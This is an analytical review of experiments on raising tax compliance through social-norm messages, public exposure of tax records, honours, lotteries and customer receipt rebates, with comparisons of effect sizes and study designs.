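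The message also understated non-payment, because the municipality counted as non-payers only the 30 per cent who had basically never paid. In a typical billing period it collected about 40 per cent of what was due, so many of the rest were behind as well. A resident who knew several people in arrears could reasonably have doubted the claim. Some may instead have taken it to mean that three in ten people get away with not paying. Castro and Scartascini tried to word the message to discourage this reading. But they found that responses differed with people's payment records, wealth and public services, and concluded that not everyone had changed their beliefs in the same direction.

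### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Compared with | Effect of the norm message |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2011 (strongest version) | Standard reminder | +3.8 points after 23 days, +1.0 after 70 |
| Lima | No letter | +5.1 points |
| Lima | Plain reminder | +2.1 points, not significant |
| Junín | Same bill, no message | No average effect |
| Guatemala | No letter | +13.97 dollars per taxpayer |
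| Guatemala | Same letter, no norm | +6.69 dollars per taxpayer |

Studies disagree partly because they use different comparisons. Letters telling people how many others comply have the largest measured effect when compared with no letter, because that effect includes the effect of being reminded. In Junín everyone received a bill, so the comparison measured the effect of the message alone.

The trials also differed in who received the message. The British and Guatemalan authorities wrote only to people who were already late, so their letters could not discourage anyone who had paid. Junín put its message on the bills of both good and bad payers. However, not all late payers are responsive. In the second British trial, the effects were larger among people who had not been late in the previous two years, and habitual late payers responded significantly to only three of the thirteen messages.

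People's prior beliefs should matter too, as Manwaring and Tanner (2024) point out. Kettle and colleagues think that a message citing a compliance rate of only 64.5 per cent worked in Guatemala because people there assumed that evasion was much worse. By contrast, Marsha Blumenthal, Charles Christian and Joel Slemrod found no effect from a norm message in an experiment in Minnesota. Actual compliance there was 93 per cent, according to Del Carpio, and nobody had asked taxpayers what they believed it was. If they already thought that nearly everyone complied, they learned nothing new from the message.

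The Minnesota study concerned what people declared, which is harder to change than whether they pay a known debt. People lose very little by settling such a debt a month early, but if they declare hidden income, they owe more tax this year and perhaps every year after. Kettle, Hernandez and colleagues (2017), in *Failure to CAPTCHA Attention*, tried short messages prompting honesty just before people filed their returns online in Guatemala. The trial covered 627,242 taxpayers and more than three million declarations, a far larger sample than in any of the payment trials, and found no effect. It tested honesty prompts rather than norms in particular, but the results suggest that success with late payers may not carry over to truthful reporting.

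There is less evidence on firms than on individuals. Castro and Scartascini left companies out because a clerk might open the bill after the owner had decided whether to pay. Kettle and colleagues got similar results for firms and individuals in 2016, and believed theirs was the first trial in which a moral message raised payments by businesses. They describe an earlier Israeli trial with 4,395 corporations in which a message about the social costs of not paying did not change payments, but the firms claimed more VAT deductions.

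### When the average is bad news

A norm message can do harm when it tells people that they are doing more than they need to. Slemrod, Rehman and Waseem (2020), in *How Do Taxpayers Respond to Public Disclosure and Social Recognition Programs?*, raise the possibility that public tax records reduce compliance by revealing that others comply even less. They cite a 2007 experiment in which Wesley Schultz and colleagues told Californian households how much electricity they used and how much their neighbours used on average. Households that had been using more than the average cut back, but those that had been using less began to use more. A smiling face drawn on the notes for the frugal households, as a sign of approval, largely prevented this increase.

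An American company later sent several hundred thousand homes similar comparisons that also praised frugal households. In a 2011 evaluation, Hunt Allcott found that they reduced electricity use by only a small percentage. Even a small reduction can be worthwhile because a letter costs so little.

People who comply more than average can drift down toward the average only where it is possible to comply slightly less. A household can always use a little more power, and a firm that chooses how much of its sales to declare can declare a little less, but a resident who owes a fixed property tax cannot pay slightly less without becoming a defaulter. An AI developer that learns its rivals test their models less thoroughly can also cut back its own testing. An authority can avoid the problem by writing only to those who fall short, as the British one did, or by praising the rest. Neither approach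 helps where average compliance is poor, as it was for many of the firms that got the Dhaka letters.

### Norms compared with enforcement

According to Kettle and colleagues, a 2014 review by Hallsworth found that most attempts to make enforcement seem more likely or harsher raised compliance, though often only slightly. Of 22 studies that included other kinds of message, half found a significant effect. This tally gives small trials the same weight as large ones. Armenak Antinyan and Zareh Asatryan's meta-analysis of tax nudges, which pools effect sizes instead, also finds that messages about audits and penalties raise compliance more than appeals to tax morale, which include norm messages. *What motivates people to pay their taxes?*, by Floyd, Hallsworth and colleagues, found much the same in further experiments, where the messages that changed compliance most described how the tax collector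 monitors people and enforces the law.

Lima is a partial exception. Some residents learned that the municipality had started legal proceedings against 70 per cent of the previous year's non-payers. This raised payment by 2.4 percentage points, about half as much as a letter saying how many others paid, although the difference between the two is not significant. A letter with both facts did no better than the one about others' payment alone.

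An authority with weak audits cannot always choose the stronger message, a warning, because the warning has to be true, or at least fit what recipients have experienced. Junín could quote its own interest rate, and Lima could cite its own court cases. A tax office that checks 2 per cent of returns would weaken its warning by printing that figure. If its payment rate is high, however, it can truthfully announce that rate without employing another auditor.

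Getting firms to register may take more than a letter, whatever the letter says. Gustavo de Andrade, Miriam Bruhn and David McKenzie ran an experiment in Brazil in which some informal firms received information about how to register and others were visited by a municipal inspector. The inspections increased registration, but the information did not. The information was practical advice and didn't mention how many other firms comply, so the result is only indirect evidence about norm messages. It may still apply to them, because an unregistered firm that ignores a letter may never be contacted again, whereas a late taxpayer is already on the authority's books and expects to hear from it again.

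## Telling firms that their neighbours will see their tax record

With the Dhaka letters of 2013, Chetty and colleagues could compare a norm message with peer exposure and public recognition in the same markets.

### Eight versions of one letter

The researchers started with 32,432 firms in the south of the city and used a survey to pick out 23,034 that were relevant for VAT. They grouped these into 1,522 clusters of 3 to 80 firms, with a median of 10. A cluster was often a block of an outdoor market or one floor of an indoor one. Every firm in a cluster got the same version of the letter, because shopkeepers on one floor talk to each other and showing a firm's record to its neighbours involves them too.

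The letters reached 16,252 firms. Most of the rest had closed after the survey but before any letter arrived, so the closures are unlikely to have distorted the comparison between versions of the letter.

Every letter listed the firm's own tax record and the other firms in its cluster and, according to J-PAL, announced a second letter in six weeks. Even the plainest version could have alarmed a firm that thought the tax office didn't know about it. Every group received a letter, so the experiment cannot measure that alarm by random comparison. Ahmed and colleagues planned to estimate it by looking at firms just outside the study area.

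The researchers varied three additions to the letter: a norm message about the firm's own cluster, an offer of a gold, silver or bronze card, and a warning that the second letter would reveal the firm's tax record to its peers. A firm's card depended on its cluster's compliance as well as its own. To protect firms' privacy, they planned to put firms into categories in the second letter and leave out the exact amounts paid.

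A letter could contain any combination of the three additions, or none, which made eight versions. Each version went to between 1,833 and 2,178 firms. About 8,300 firms got the exposure warning and about 8,000 did not.

Exposure can shame a firm only if people think it ought to pay and don't already know that it hasn't. The survey suggested that both conditions held. Ahmed and colleagues found that 98 per cent of firms agreed that paying tax is a duty, although only 24 per cent agreed that most firms are truthful about their taxes. Firms also greatly overestimated their neighbours' compliance. On average, they guessed that 70 per cent of firms in their area were registered, when the true share was 34 per cent, and that 45 per cent met their tax obligations, when fewer than one in ten paid anything.

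### Where the warning worked

Chetty and colleagues divided the clusters by the share of their firms that had paid VAT in 2012. In clusters where fewer than 15 per cent had paid, no version of the letter had a statistically significant effect on the share of firms paying. In the other clusters, the exposure warning raised that share by 3.4 percentage points. Among firms in these clusters that had paid nothing in 2012, it raised the share paying by 6 points, from about 5 to 11 per cent.

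| Clusters where at least 15% had paid, June to October 2013 | Control | Norm message | Card offer | Peer exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that paid | 30% | 30% | 29% | 34% |
| 2012 non-payers that paid | 5% | 4% | 4% | 11% |
| Average payment, all firms (taka) | 2,611 | 2,600 | 2,423 | 3,057 |
| Average payment, 2012 non-payers (taka) | 342 | 300 | 292 | 901 |

The norm message had no visible effect even in these clusters. This is less surprising given that the true rates were probably lower than most firms had guessed.

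Average payments were 17 per cent higher with the exposure warning, but accounts differ on what this means. J-PAL describes it as the increase among firms that decided to pay. The researchers' own brief describes it as the increase across all firms, including those that paid nothing, and its averages show that the brief is right. An average of 2,611 taka makes no sense for payers alone when the flat VAT package costs 9,000. Dividing each average by the share of firms that paid gives about 8,700 taka per payer in the control group and 9,000 with the warning, a rise of only 3 per cent. Most of the extra money therefore came from more firms paying. (The researchers counted any payment above 10,000 taka as 10,000, to stop a few large payments from swamping the rest, so these averages would miss a rise among the biggest payers.)

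Many of the extra payments were for exactly the package amount of 9,000 taka. The brief reports that the share of firms paying this amount rose by 17 percentage points and the share paying more rose by 6 points. These are presumably shares of the firms that paid, since the share of all firms paying anything rose by only 3.4 points. Few businesses in the area were thought small enough for the package, so many of the new payers probably still owed more, and their neighbours may have known this. But many firms seem to have been content to appear on the list as having paid something.

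The International Growth Centre's *Increasing Tax Compliance through Social Recognition in Bangladesh*, a report of a seminar held by the body that commissioned the study, puts the cost of the letters at 23 taka per firm and the benefit at 108, or about five to one. The total gain of 870,000 taka comes to about 105 taka for each of the roughly 8,300 firms that got the warning, so the benefit figure seems to include the clusters where the warning had no effect. In the clusters where it worked, the average payment rose by 446 taka, about 19 times the cost of a letter. An authority that knows which markets already have some taxpayers could write only to those. However, the cost covers only printing and delivery, and an authority with poor records would first have to match its files to actual shops, as the researchers did.

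### How much of the effect is real

Some of the measured increase in payments may reflect better recording rather than more tax paid. Firms pay their VAT at a bank, and Chetty and colleagues acknowledge that the warning may have led some firms that were going to pay anyway to make sure the tax office recorded it. Every letter gave firms the chance to correct their records, but those that expected their neighbours to see the record had more reason to do so. Poor recording would also help explain why the effect was concentrated among the 2012 "non-payers", since some of them may have paid that year without getting credit for it. The researchers could not tell how much of the effect came from better recording, which is useful to a tax office but brings in no money by itself.

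The division at 15 per cent also needs care, because researchers who choose where to divide a sample after seeing the results can find an effect on one side by chance. The December 2012 design paper by Ahmed and colleagues lists the planned comparisons between versions of the letter but doesn't mention 15 per cent. Anyone relying on the division should check whether entry 2070 of the American Economic Association's trial registry, to which J-PAL links the study, includes it with a date before the results.

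There is some reason to think that the researchers didn't choose the 15 per cent cutoff just to suit the data. In a typical cluster of ten firms, "under 15 per cent" means that at most one had paid. In a policy brief written before the results, Ahmed and colleagues singled out clusters with one taxpayer or none, and warned that exposure there might reduce compliance by showing firms how little they stood to lose by not paying. Exposure did not significantly reduce compliance in those clusters, although payment there had little room to fall.

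The 2014 brief gives no standard errors, but its figures allow a rough estimate. The revenue gain implies that about 2,000 firms in the higher-paying clusters got the exposure warning. If a similar number did not get it, the 3.4-point effect has a standard error of about 1.5 points, or more if firms in the same cluster behave alike. Chance could explain a fair part of the effect. The 6-point effect on earlier non-payers is more certain, because so few of them would have paid otherwise. The brief gives no estimate for the low-paying clusters, where a small effect could have gone undetected.

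The results cover only five months, from June to October 2013. Payments in the exposure group jumped in the month when the letters went out, which suggests the letters caused the rise, but nobody has reported whether these firms paid again the following year. A later summary, the International Growth Centre's *Taxpayer recognition programme*, says that firms paid more "the following year" after receiving information about their neighbours. The researchers' brief, which is the better guide, describes payments in the months around a promise to share that information. It does not report how firms reacted once they had seen each other's records, which would matter for a scheme that repeats every quarter, as the researchers originally planned.

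Neither the brief nor J-PAL reports whether more firms registered, although J-PAL says the researchers monitored registration records. This is a large gap, because about two-thirds of the surveyed firms were not on the register. More than a decade after the experiment, J-PAL still calls the results preliminary and lists the 2014 brief as the only paper.

### Why the cards made no difference

The card offer had no visible effect on payment, even in clusters where the exposure warning worked. One likely reason is that a firm could earn a card only if a set share of its cluster also complied. Ahmed and colleagues added this condition to give firms a reason to put pressure on each other.

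Suppose five firms in a cluster of ten have to pay before any of them gets a card (the threshold is invented, as the published accounts don't give the real one). A firm that pays then needs at least four of the other nine to pay too. If each of them has a 30 per cent chance of paying, which is about the rate in the higher-paying clusters, the firm has a 27 per cent chance of getting its card. If each has a 5 per cent chance, the firm's own chance is less than one in a thousand, and few shopkeepers would pay 9,000 taka for so small a chance.

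The condition also made the card a poor signal. A shop might have paid its tax but received no card because its cluster fell short, so customers could not blame a shop for not having one. Under the exposure warning, a firm's entry on the list depended only on what that firm had done.

No version of the letter offered a card for a firm's own compliance alone, so the experiment cannot show whether dropping the condition would have helped. An indirect test is to look at the firms that got both the card offer and the exposure warning, whose neighbours would have known which firms had kept the cluster from getting its cards. If firms do put pressure on each other, cards should have worked better for these firms than for others. The brief reports results for each addition but not for the combinations.

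The cards might have failed even without the condition. They brought no benefit besides status, and a card impresses people only if the shop displays it and customers know what it means. Ahmed and colleagues had first proposed, in 2011, regular mailings that would name the top taxpayers in each market area to their peers, which would have guaranteed the winners an audience.

It is also unclear what firms had to do to earn a card. According to the brief, firms received gold, silver or bronze cards based on their tax compliance, which matches the original design. J-PAL describes a single certificate for firms that completed their VAT filing in a cluster that met a minimum filing rate. The brief is probably the safer source because it is the researchers' own account, but J-PAL gives details of the letters that the brief leaves out, and the final wording may have differed from the plan. If J-PAL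 is right, the offer rewarded filing while the reported results measure payment, so the cards could have increased filing without the results showing it. In both accounts, the award depended partly on the cluster.

### Voting records sent to the neighbours

The best-known experiment on peer exposure concerns voting. In *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008) studied 180,002 households in Michigan before the August 2006 primary. They sent about 80,000 of them one of four mailings and sent the rest nothing. In the United States, the public can look up whether a person has voted, though not for whom.

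The researchers began with the usual economic account, in which someone votes if the benefit exceeds the cost C. The chance that one vote decides the election is tiny, so nearly all the benefit has to come from a sense of duty and from what other people will think. In their version, a citizen votes if

pB + β₁D + π(α + β₃D) > C

- pB is the chance of casting the deciding vote times what the citizen would gain from it, which is close to zero.
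- D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and β₁ is its weight.
- π is the chance, as the citizen sees it, that others will learn whether he voted.
- α is how much he cares about their learning it.
- β₃ allows publicity to strengthen the sense of duty or, if it is negative, to crowd it out.

If β₃ is negative enough, publicity could reduce turnout. The researchers took this possibility seriously, citing experiments in which telling people not to litter made them litter more.

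The four mailings raised π in steps. The first urged people to do their civic duty, and the second added that researchers would study their turnout from public records. The "Self" mailing showed which members of the household had voted in recent elections. The "Neighbors" mailing showed the household's record and those of others on the block, under the heading "What if your neighbors knew whether you voted?" The last two also promised an updated list after the election.

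All four mailings raised turnout, and those that applied more pressure raised it more. The Self mailing added more than 4 percentage points and the Neighbors mailing added 8.1, according to J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*. The Yale Alumni Magazine's *Keeping up with the Joneses at the polls* reports that Donald Green, one of the researchers, had expected only 2.5 points from the Neighbors mailing. Publicity may still have weakened some people's sense of duty, but if it did, concern about the neighbours outweighed that effect.

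The 8.1 points in Michigan and the 3.4 in Dhaka are measured against different comparison groups. The Michigan comparison is with households that got no mailing, whereas every Dhaka firm got a letter showing its own record. The nearest equivalent in Michigan is the gap between the Neighbors and Self mailings, which is between 3 and 4 points. The similarity to the Dhaka result is partly luck, since voting takes an hour or so and the VAT package costs 9,000 taka. The Neighbors mailing also combined exposure with a norm message, because it showed each household how its neighbours had behaved. The Dhaka letters separated the two, and the norm message alone had no effect.

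The Michigan sample suited this kind of pressure. Gerber and colleagues left out blocks with many flats and streets with very few addresses, so most recipients lived in ordinary residential streets. They also left out households likely to vote by post, many of whom would have decided before the mailing arrived. The election also attracted little attention, and Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *The Generalizability of Social Pressure Effects on Turnout Across High-Salience Electoral Contexts*, raise the concern that results from such elections may not hold in more prominent ones.

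Many households that were sent their neighbours' voting records disliked the pressure and rang the number on the mailing to ask to be taken off the list, according to J-PAL. A political campaign can accept some annoyance in return for higher turnout, but a tax office has to deal with the same firms every year. The Dhaka estimate of benefits does not account for their resentment.

### Why the neighbours have to be paying too

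In Dhaka, warning firms that their neighbours would see their tax record raised compliance where a good number of firms already paid, but had no detectable effect where almost none did. This counts against two versions of Bénabou and Tirole's model, the one in which willing people are rare and the single-peaked one they prefer, because both predict more pressure when compliance is very low than when it is moderate.

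The version in which unwilling people are rare, so that not complying brings stigma, fits better because the pressure rises with compliance. But it rises so slowly that it can hardly explain an effect that appears in one market and not in the next. With the numbers used earlier to illustrate that version, the gap between how people regard payers and non-payers is only about 8 per cent wider when 30 per cent pay than when 5 per cent do.

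The International Growth Centre's seminar report attributes the result to pressure on firms that deviate from the local norm. That norm can't be what most firms do, because even in the higher-paying clusters only 30 per cent of control firms paid during the study. A visible minority of payers was apparently enough to create the pressure. The Michigan evidence is consistent with this, since only 17.7 per cent of the state's registered voters turned out for the primary.

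A simpler explanation is that the audience differed. In the model, onlookers admire willingness to comply whether or not they comply themselves. In a real market, a shopkeeper who pays VAT has a reason to resent a neighbour who doesn't and can therefore charge less, but a shopkeeper who has never paid has no grounds to complain. The weight of other people's opinion, μ in the model, would then depend on how many of those people pay, and could be close to zero in a cluster with no payers.

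The researchers could randomly assign the letters but not how many firms in a cluster already paid, so the clusters may also have differed in other ways. Larger firms are more likely to pay VAT, so the higher-paying clusters probably had more firms that could afford 9,000 taka and had a reputation to protect. A fairer test would first raise the number of payers in some randomly chosen markets, perhaps by sending inspectors, and then warn firms in all the markets about exposure.

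Concern for image is the most plausible explanation for the pattern, although some of the response may have been firms correcting their records. Fear of an audit explains it less well, because a firm that took the warning as a sign of closer inspection should have been frightened whether or not its neighbours paid, unless it thought that inspectors visit only the better markets. Learning from others also explains it poorly, since firms that were told their cluster's payment rate did not respond.

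Chetty and colleagues recommended that the authority require market associations to display lists of firms' tax information inside shopping centres. They thought customers might then favour firms that pay, and that a larger scheme could raise far more than their study predicted. At the 2014 seminar, the authority's chairman said a committee was looking at how to adapt and expand the idea. The experiment tested only exposure to neighbouring firms, so how customers would react is unknown. In markets where almost nobody pays, shopkeepers who had overestimated their neighbours' compliance would also learn from the list that not paying is normal.

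## Honours, certificates and prizes for compliance

The cards in Dhaka offered firms only status. Other governments have offered grander honours, added prizes or paid third parties. These are all called rewards, but they work differently. An honour works through what others think of the recipient. A prize is worth having even if nobody hears who won it. A payment to a third party, such as a customer who asks for a receipt, gives that person a reason to check on the firm that owes the tax.

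### Pakistan's card for top taxpayers

In July 2012, Pakistan's government announced a Taxpayers Privileges and Honour Card for the 100 largest payers of income tax in each of four categories: companies, partnerships, self-employed people and employees. According to Slemrod and colleagues, who studied the card alongside the country's public tax directory, holders could attend an annual awards ceremony hosted by the prime minister and state dinners on two national holidays. They also got fast-track immigration, free passports, access to airport VIP lounges and a larger baggage allowance. The card was valid for a year, and a company's privileges went to its chief executive.

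A taxpayer ranked 110th could get onto the list by paying somewhat more the next year, and one ranked 90th could easily drop off it. One ranked 600th had no realistic chance. If taxpayers valued the card, payments should therefore have grown unusually fast near rank 100 once it existed. The researchers took the top 1,000 taxpayers in each category and measured how much each one's payment grew from one year to the next. They then calculated

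effect = (near after − near before) − (others after − others before)

where "near" is the average growth among taxpayers ranked 71st to 130th, "others" is the average growth in the rest of the top 1,000, and "before" and "after" refer to the start of the scheme. Subtracting the change among the others removes anything that affected all large taxpayers alike, such as a good year for the economy.

The effect was 17 log points, or nearly 19 per cent. (A log point is about 1 per cent when the change is small.) The standard error was about 6, so the true effect could plausibly lie between 5 and 29 log points. The estimate fell to 14 log points when the researchers widened the group to ranks 51 to 150, as one would expect if the card mattered most to those closest to the line. Slemrod and colleagues give the same main estimate of 17 in the version published in 2022.

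Payments near rank 100 might have been growing faster for some other reason, such as rising inequality among the rich. The researchers ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. They first used only data from before the card, pretended it had started in 2010, and found an effect of 1 log point. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because the standard error was 10, so the test could have missed a false effect nearly as large as the real one. They also tested taxpayers ranked 151st to 350th, in groups of fifty, who were too far down to compete for a card. The estimates for these groups were all between −3 and +3 log points, with standard errors of 6 or 7, which is better evidence that something happened near the cutoff in particular.

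### Which taxpayers wanted the card

The overall effect hides large differences between the four categories. The separate estimates cover taxpayers ranked 81st to 120th.

| Category | Extra growth in tax paid (log points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 41.2 | 11.5 |
| Employees | 21.5 | 14.3 |
| Partnerships | 3.6 | 10.5 |
| Self-employed people | −3.3 | 20.5 |

Only companies clearly responded. An authority would most like to see an effect among self-employed people, because they can hide income far more easily than employees, but the estimate for them is too imprecise to be much evidence either way.

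Some of the rise among companies after the card was introduced may have been a recovery. In 2010 and 2011, before the card existed, growth among companies near the cutoff was about 44 log points lower than in earlier years, relative to other large companies. When the researchers allowed for this, the estimated effect fell to 27 log points with a standard error of 13, which is only just statistically significant. I think the card probably had an effect on companies, but its size is very uncertain.

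Slemrod and colleagues suggest that companies responded because advertising the honour can increase their sales. If so, firms that sell to the public should have responded most. The estimates for banks, food companies and textile companies fit this prediction, but none differs significantly from the estimate for other firms. The differences are clearer for foreign-owned companies and drug makers, which did not respond. Drug makers' customers will buy medicine whatever they think of the firm's taxes.

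Another explanation the researchers mention is that the chief executive enjoys the dinners and the airport lounge while the shareholders pay the extra tax. This could explain the result for foreign-owned companies, if a parent company monitors the head of its Pakistani subsidiary more closely than scattered shareholders would. Every card came with both the honour and the privileges, so the study cannot separate their effects.

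### An honour for size

The card goes to those who pay the most tax, whether or not they pay all they owe. A company that owes 2 billion rupees and pays half ranks far above one that owes 200 million and pays in full. Ranking by payment requires no audits, but it cannot show whether a company declared enough.

Companies can't easily cheat their way onto the list, because a company that exaggerates its tax bill has to pay the exaggerated amount. But a company could bring forward profits from next year to get a better rank this year, which would raise payments near the cutoff without making anyone more honest. The study measures growth in payments, so its results would not distinguish this shift in timing from more honest reporting.

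A list of 100 also does not reach most taxpayers. Ranks 71 to 130 in four categories come to 240 taxpayers a year in the whole country. These taxpayers are so large that the extra tax is still worth having. Slemrod and colleagues estimate that companies ranked 80th to 120th paid an extra 19.6 billion rupees in the years after the card began, or 1.5 per cent of all the income tax paid by the top 1,000 companies. An authority could reach more taxpayers by publishing a separate list for each city or trade, since people would compete around each list's cutoff. But a place on a longer or more local list would probably impress fewer people, and the authority could not offer everyone listed dinner with the prime minister.

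Some people don't want to be publicly recognised for paying tax. In *Public Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, Manwaring and Regan (2023) tested publicly recognising people who paid property tax in Uganda and publicly reporting those who didn't. Both policies raised little revenue and were less effective than simple reminders about enforcement. Manwaring and Regan think that people don't want others to know they are liable for the tax at all. For example, honouring a landlord for paying tax on his rents also reveals his rental income to relatives and neighbours, some of whom may ask him for a loan.

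### A year without tax in Montevideo

In 2004, Montevideo, the capital of Uruguay, began holding a lottery that exempted winners from a municipal tax for a year. The scheme covered four taxes, on property, vehicles, sewage and individual residents, and automatically entered anyone who was fully up to date. The prize was substantial. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of a Tax Holiday Lottery in Uruguay*, property tax averaged about 245 dollars a year, and residents were paying only 65 per cent of their bills on time.

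The city drew the winners at random, so Dunning, Monestier and colleagues (*Disrupting Compliance*, 2025) could compare them with other punctual taxpayers who had entered and lost. After the winners' free year, the share of them paying on time was 3 to 4 percentage points lower than among the losers, and the difference lasted for up to two years. The researchers also sent out flyers about the lottery to test whether the hope of winning would encourage people to pay. The flyers made no meaningful difference, whether or not the recipients were eligible.

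One possible reason is crowding out. Winners may have come to see paying tax as something that deserves a prize, and felt less obliged to pay without one. The researchers instead think the winners lost the habit of paying during a year without bills, since most people in Montevideo paid by taking a paper bill to a kiosk.

*The Tax Break That Broke the Habit* (2025), the researchers' own summary, sets out the evidence for the habit explanation. Payment did not fall among winners who paid by automatic bank debit. This fits the habit explanation but doesn't rule out crowding out, because someone who resented paying would have had to cancel the debit to stop. The vehicle-tax lottery is more informative, because its winners still had small payments to make during their free year, and their compliance did not fall afterwards. If winning a prize had weakened people's sense of duty, their compliance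 should have fallen too. Winners with a long record of paying on time also recovered faster than those with a patchier record, perhaps because their habit was stronger.

After seeing the results, the city replaced the tax holidays with one-off rebates, so winners now keep paying their bills. The harm in Montevideo therefore came more from the form of the prize than from giving one, although the flyers suggest that the prize didn't do much good either.

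### A new pavement in Santa Fe

Property owners in Santa Fe, Argentina, must build and maintain the pavement in front of their property. In December 2008, the city announced that it would rebuild the pavement for 400 owners drawn from those who had settled their 2008 property tax by 12 January. This prize did not interrupt anyone's payments. The city drew the winners in late February from 72,742 eligible properties and announced them in the local newspapers. Carrillo, Castro and Scartascini (2017), in *Do Rewards Work?*, used the city's payment records to follow the winners and losers until the end of 2011.

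The lottery didn't persuade people with overdue bills to pay before the deadline. The odds may explain this. An owner had a 1 in 182 chance of winning a new pavement, which cost the city about 5,250 pesos. A ticket was therefore worth about 29 pesos on average, slightly less than one month's tax for the average owner.

Winning improved later compliance. Over nearly three years, winners were 3.1 percentage points more likely than losers to pay on time, even though about 86 per cent of entrants already did. Carrillo and colleagues tried to separate the effect of public recognition from that of the new pavement. In March 2009, just after the announcement, when the city had rebuilt only one pavement, winners were 5.4 points more likely to pay on time. Among winners who never got a new pavement, the effect disappeared after about five months. Winners who got one were about 7 points more likely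 to pay on time, and this effect lasted.

Carrillo and colleagues conclude that recognition works only for a short time and that something durable and visible works for longer. But the early effect is not a clean measure of what an honour does without a prize. Besides seeing their names in the newspaper, the winners in March were expecting a pavement worth more than 14 years' tax, and some may have paid promptly for fear of losing it. The winners who never got a pavement were not a random group either, since some had ignored the city's letter, some already had a perfect pavement, and others had given their prize away. The abstract of the published version, *Public good provision and property tax compliance* (Carrillo, Castro and Scartascini, 2021), reports a lasting effect of winning the lottery and makes no separate claim about recognition.

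The prize was a very expensive way to collect tax from the winners. Each pavement cost 5,250 pesos. With an average bill of about 540 pesos in 2009, a rise of 7 percentage points in timely payment brings in roughly 38 more pesos on time per pavement each year. The winners would have paid much of that later anyway.

On average, the scheme did not encourage the neighbours to pay, which would have strengthened the financial case for it. The effect appeared only among neighbours who had been behind with their own tax, and it was largest in areas with few public services, where a new pavement would stand out most. In the worst-served areas, these neighbours became about 15 percentage points more likely to pay their bills. The researchers expected this pattern because people who were already paying had less reason to change their minds about the city. Still, this is a subgroup result from a study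 that found no average effect on neighbours, and the paper gives two different figures for the increase in on-time payment, about 7.5 percentage points in the introduction and 5.3 in the results.

Evidence from Mexico City is also a reason for caution. *The Fiscal Contract up Close* reports an experiment with large investments in local infrastructure that were hard for residents to miss and raised property values. Property tax compliance did not change, even when taxpayers received a reminder of the link between taxes and public works. If the Santa Fe pavements worked by showing people what their taxes buy, the much bigger projects in Mexico City should have worked too. It may have mattered more that in Santa Fe only people who had paid received the benefit.

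### Who responds to a reward

Germany's local church tax offers an unusual chance to study people's own motives for paying, apart from fear of a penalty. The tax is legally binding, but for a long time the church did nothing to those who didn't pay. An early draft of *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, 2014) explains that the church also encourages people to pay more than they owe, so the same tax has both evaders and donors. The experiment reported in the 2016 version threatened some taxpayers with enforcement and offered others a reward. Official tax records showed what each person really owed, which few studies of evasion can establish.

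According to Carrillo and colleagues' summary, the offer of a reward increased compliance among people who already had their own motive to pay, and reduced it among people who respond mainly to outside incentives. Crowding out predicts almost the opposite, because a reward that weakens people's own motive should do most harm to those who have one. Evaders may have taken the offer as confirmation that the church did not intend to punish them. Whatever the reason, a reward that encourages only people who were already paying doesn't help an authority with many evaders.

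The kind of reward matters too. In another experiment that Carrillo and colleagues describe, Koessler and colleagues asked taxpayers to promise to pay on time and offered a reward for keeping the promise. A non-financial reward increased compliance, while a cash reward had no effect. This fits Bénabou and Tirole's argument that money makes a good deed weaker evidence of good character, although one reward may also have been more attractive than the other.

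The clearest sign that a prize can weaken a message comes from Fortaleza, Brazil, where the city randomly divided 163,000 property taxpayers into three groups. One group got an e-mail asking them to register online, another got the same request with the offer of a lottery prize, and the third got nothing. *Nudging Taxpayer Registration* reports that both e-mails increased registration, but the one offering a prize increased it significantly less. Some recipients may have felt that a prize demeaned a civic duty. Others may have wondered whether an e-mail promising a prize in return for personal details really came from the city.

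### Paying customers to ask for receipts

None of these honours and prizes rewards anyone for discovering that a tax return is false. The Brazilian state of São Paulo has tried to reward customers for doing so through a scheme called Nota Fiscal Paulista, which began in 2007. Joana Naritomi studied it in *Consumers as Tax Auditors* (2019).

1. A customer gives the shop her taxpayer number when she pays.
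2. The shop issues a receipt with that number on it and reports the sale to the state tax office.
3. The tax office adds the receipt to the customer's online account, where she can check it.
4. She gets back a share of the tax the shop pays, and her receipts also earn her tickets for a lottery.
5. If a receipt is missing from her account, she can file a complaint against the shop.

To get her rebate, the customer has to make sure the tax office has a record of the sale, so she has a reason to do this even if she doesn't care whether the shop is honest. The office can then compare these records with the sales the shop declares.

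A shop and its customer can get around the scheme by splitting the tax. Suppose the tax on a sale is 10 reais and the customer's reward would be 2. If the shop offers her a discount of 5 to go without a receipt, both gain. This might be easy to arrange with one or two customers, but a busy shop would have to make the same offer to hundreds, any of whom could take the discount and complain anyway. If a shop hides 300 sales and each customer has a 1 in 200 chance of complaining, the chance of at least one complaint is 78 per cent. The reward can therefore be much smaller than the tax and still make evasion risky.

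Naritomi compared retailers, who sell to the public, with wholesalers, who sell mostly to other firms and so had little exposure to the scheme. She estimates that the scheme raised retailers' reported sales by at least 21 per cent over four years. The state gained less than 21 per cent in tax, because it had to pay for the rewards and because a shop that declares more sales can also declare more of its deductible purchases.

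In Allingham and Sandmo's terms, the scheme raises p, the chance of detection, without depending on anyone's reputation. It also makes firms' reports more accurate, which a list of taxpayers cannot do. However, a customer knows only what she bought and what she paid, so she can check that sale but can't tell whether the shop has invented some of its expenses.

### Bracelets for vaccinated children

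The best evidence that an honour can work without a prize comes from childhood vaccination. In *Social Signaling and Childhood Immunization* (2024), Anne Karing reports an experiment with public clinics in Sierra Leone, where a child needs five rounds of vaccination. Clinics gave children inexpensive coloured bracelets that anyone could see on their wrists. Some clinics replaced a child's yellow bracelet with a green one after the fourth round, and others did so only after the fifth. Another group of clinics let parents choose either colour at the start and keep it, so the colour revealed nothing about later visits. Comparing the other clinics with this group separates the effect of displaying a child's vaccination progress from the bracelet's appeal as a free gift or its use as a reminder.

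The green bracelet had no detectable effect when it marked the fourth round of vaccinations, but when it marked the fifth, it raised the share of children who were fully vaccinated at the age of one by about 9 percentage points. Parents saw little benefit in the fourth round but highly valued the measles vaccine, which was part of the fifth. The two bracelets were equally visible, but only the fifth-round bracelet would make other parents think better of someone for having earned it.

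This helps explain why honours for taxpayers have had mixed results. People in Pakistan already admire a company for being among the hundred biggest, whatever they think about tax, and they can see that the honour is important because the prime minister is there. A property owner in Uganda who is named as a good taxpayer may be asked for money more often than praised.

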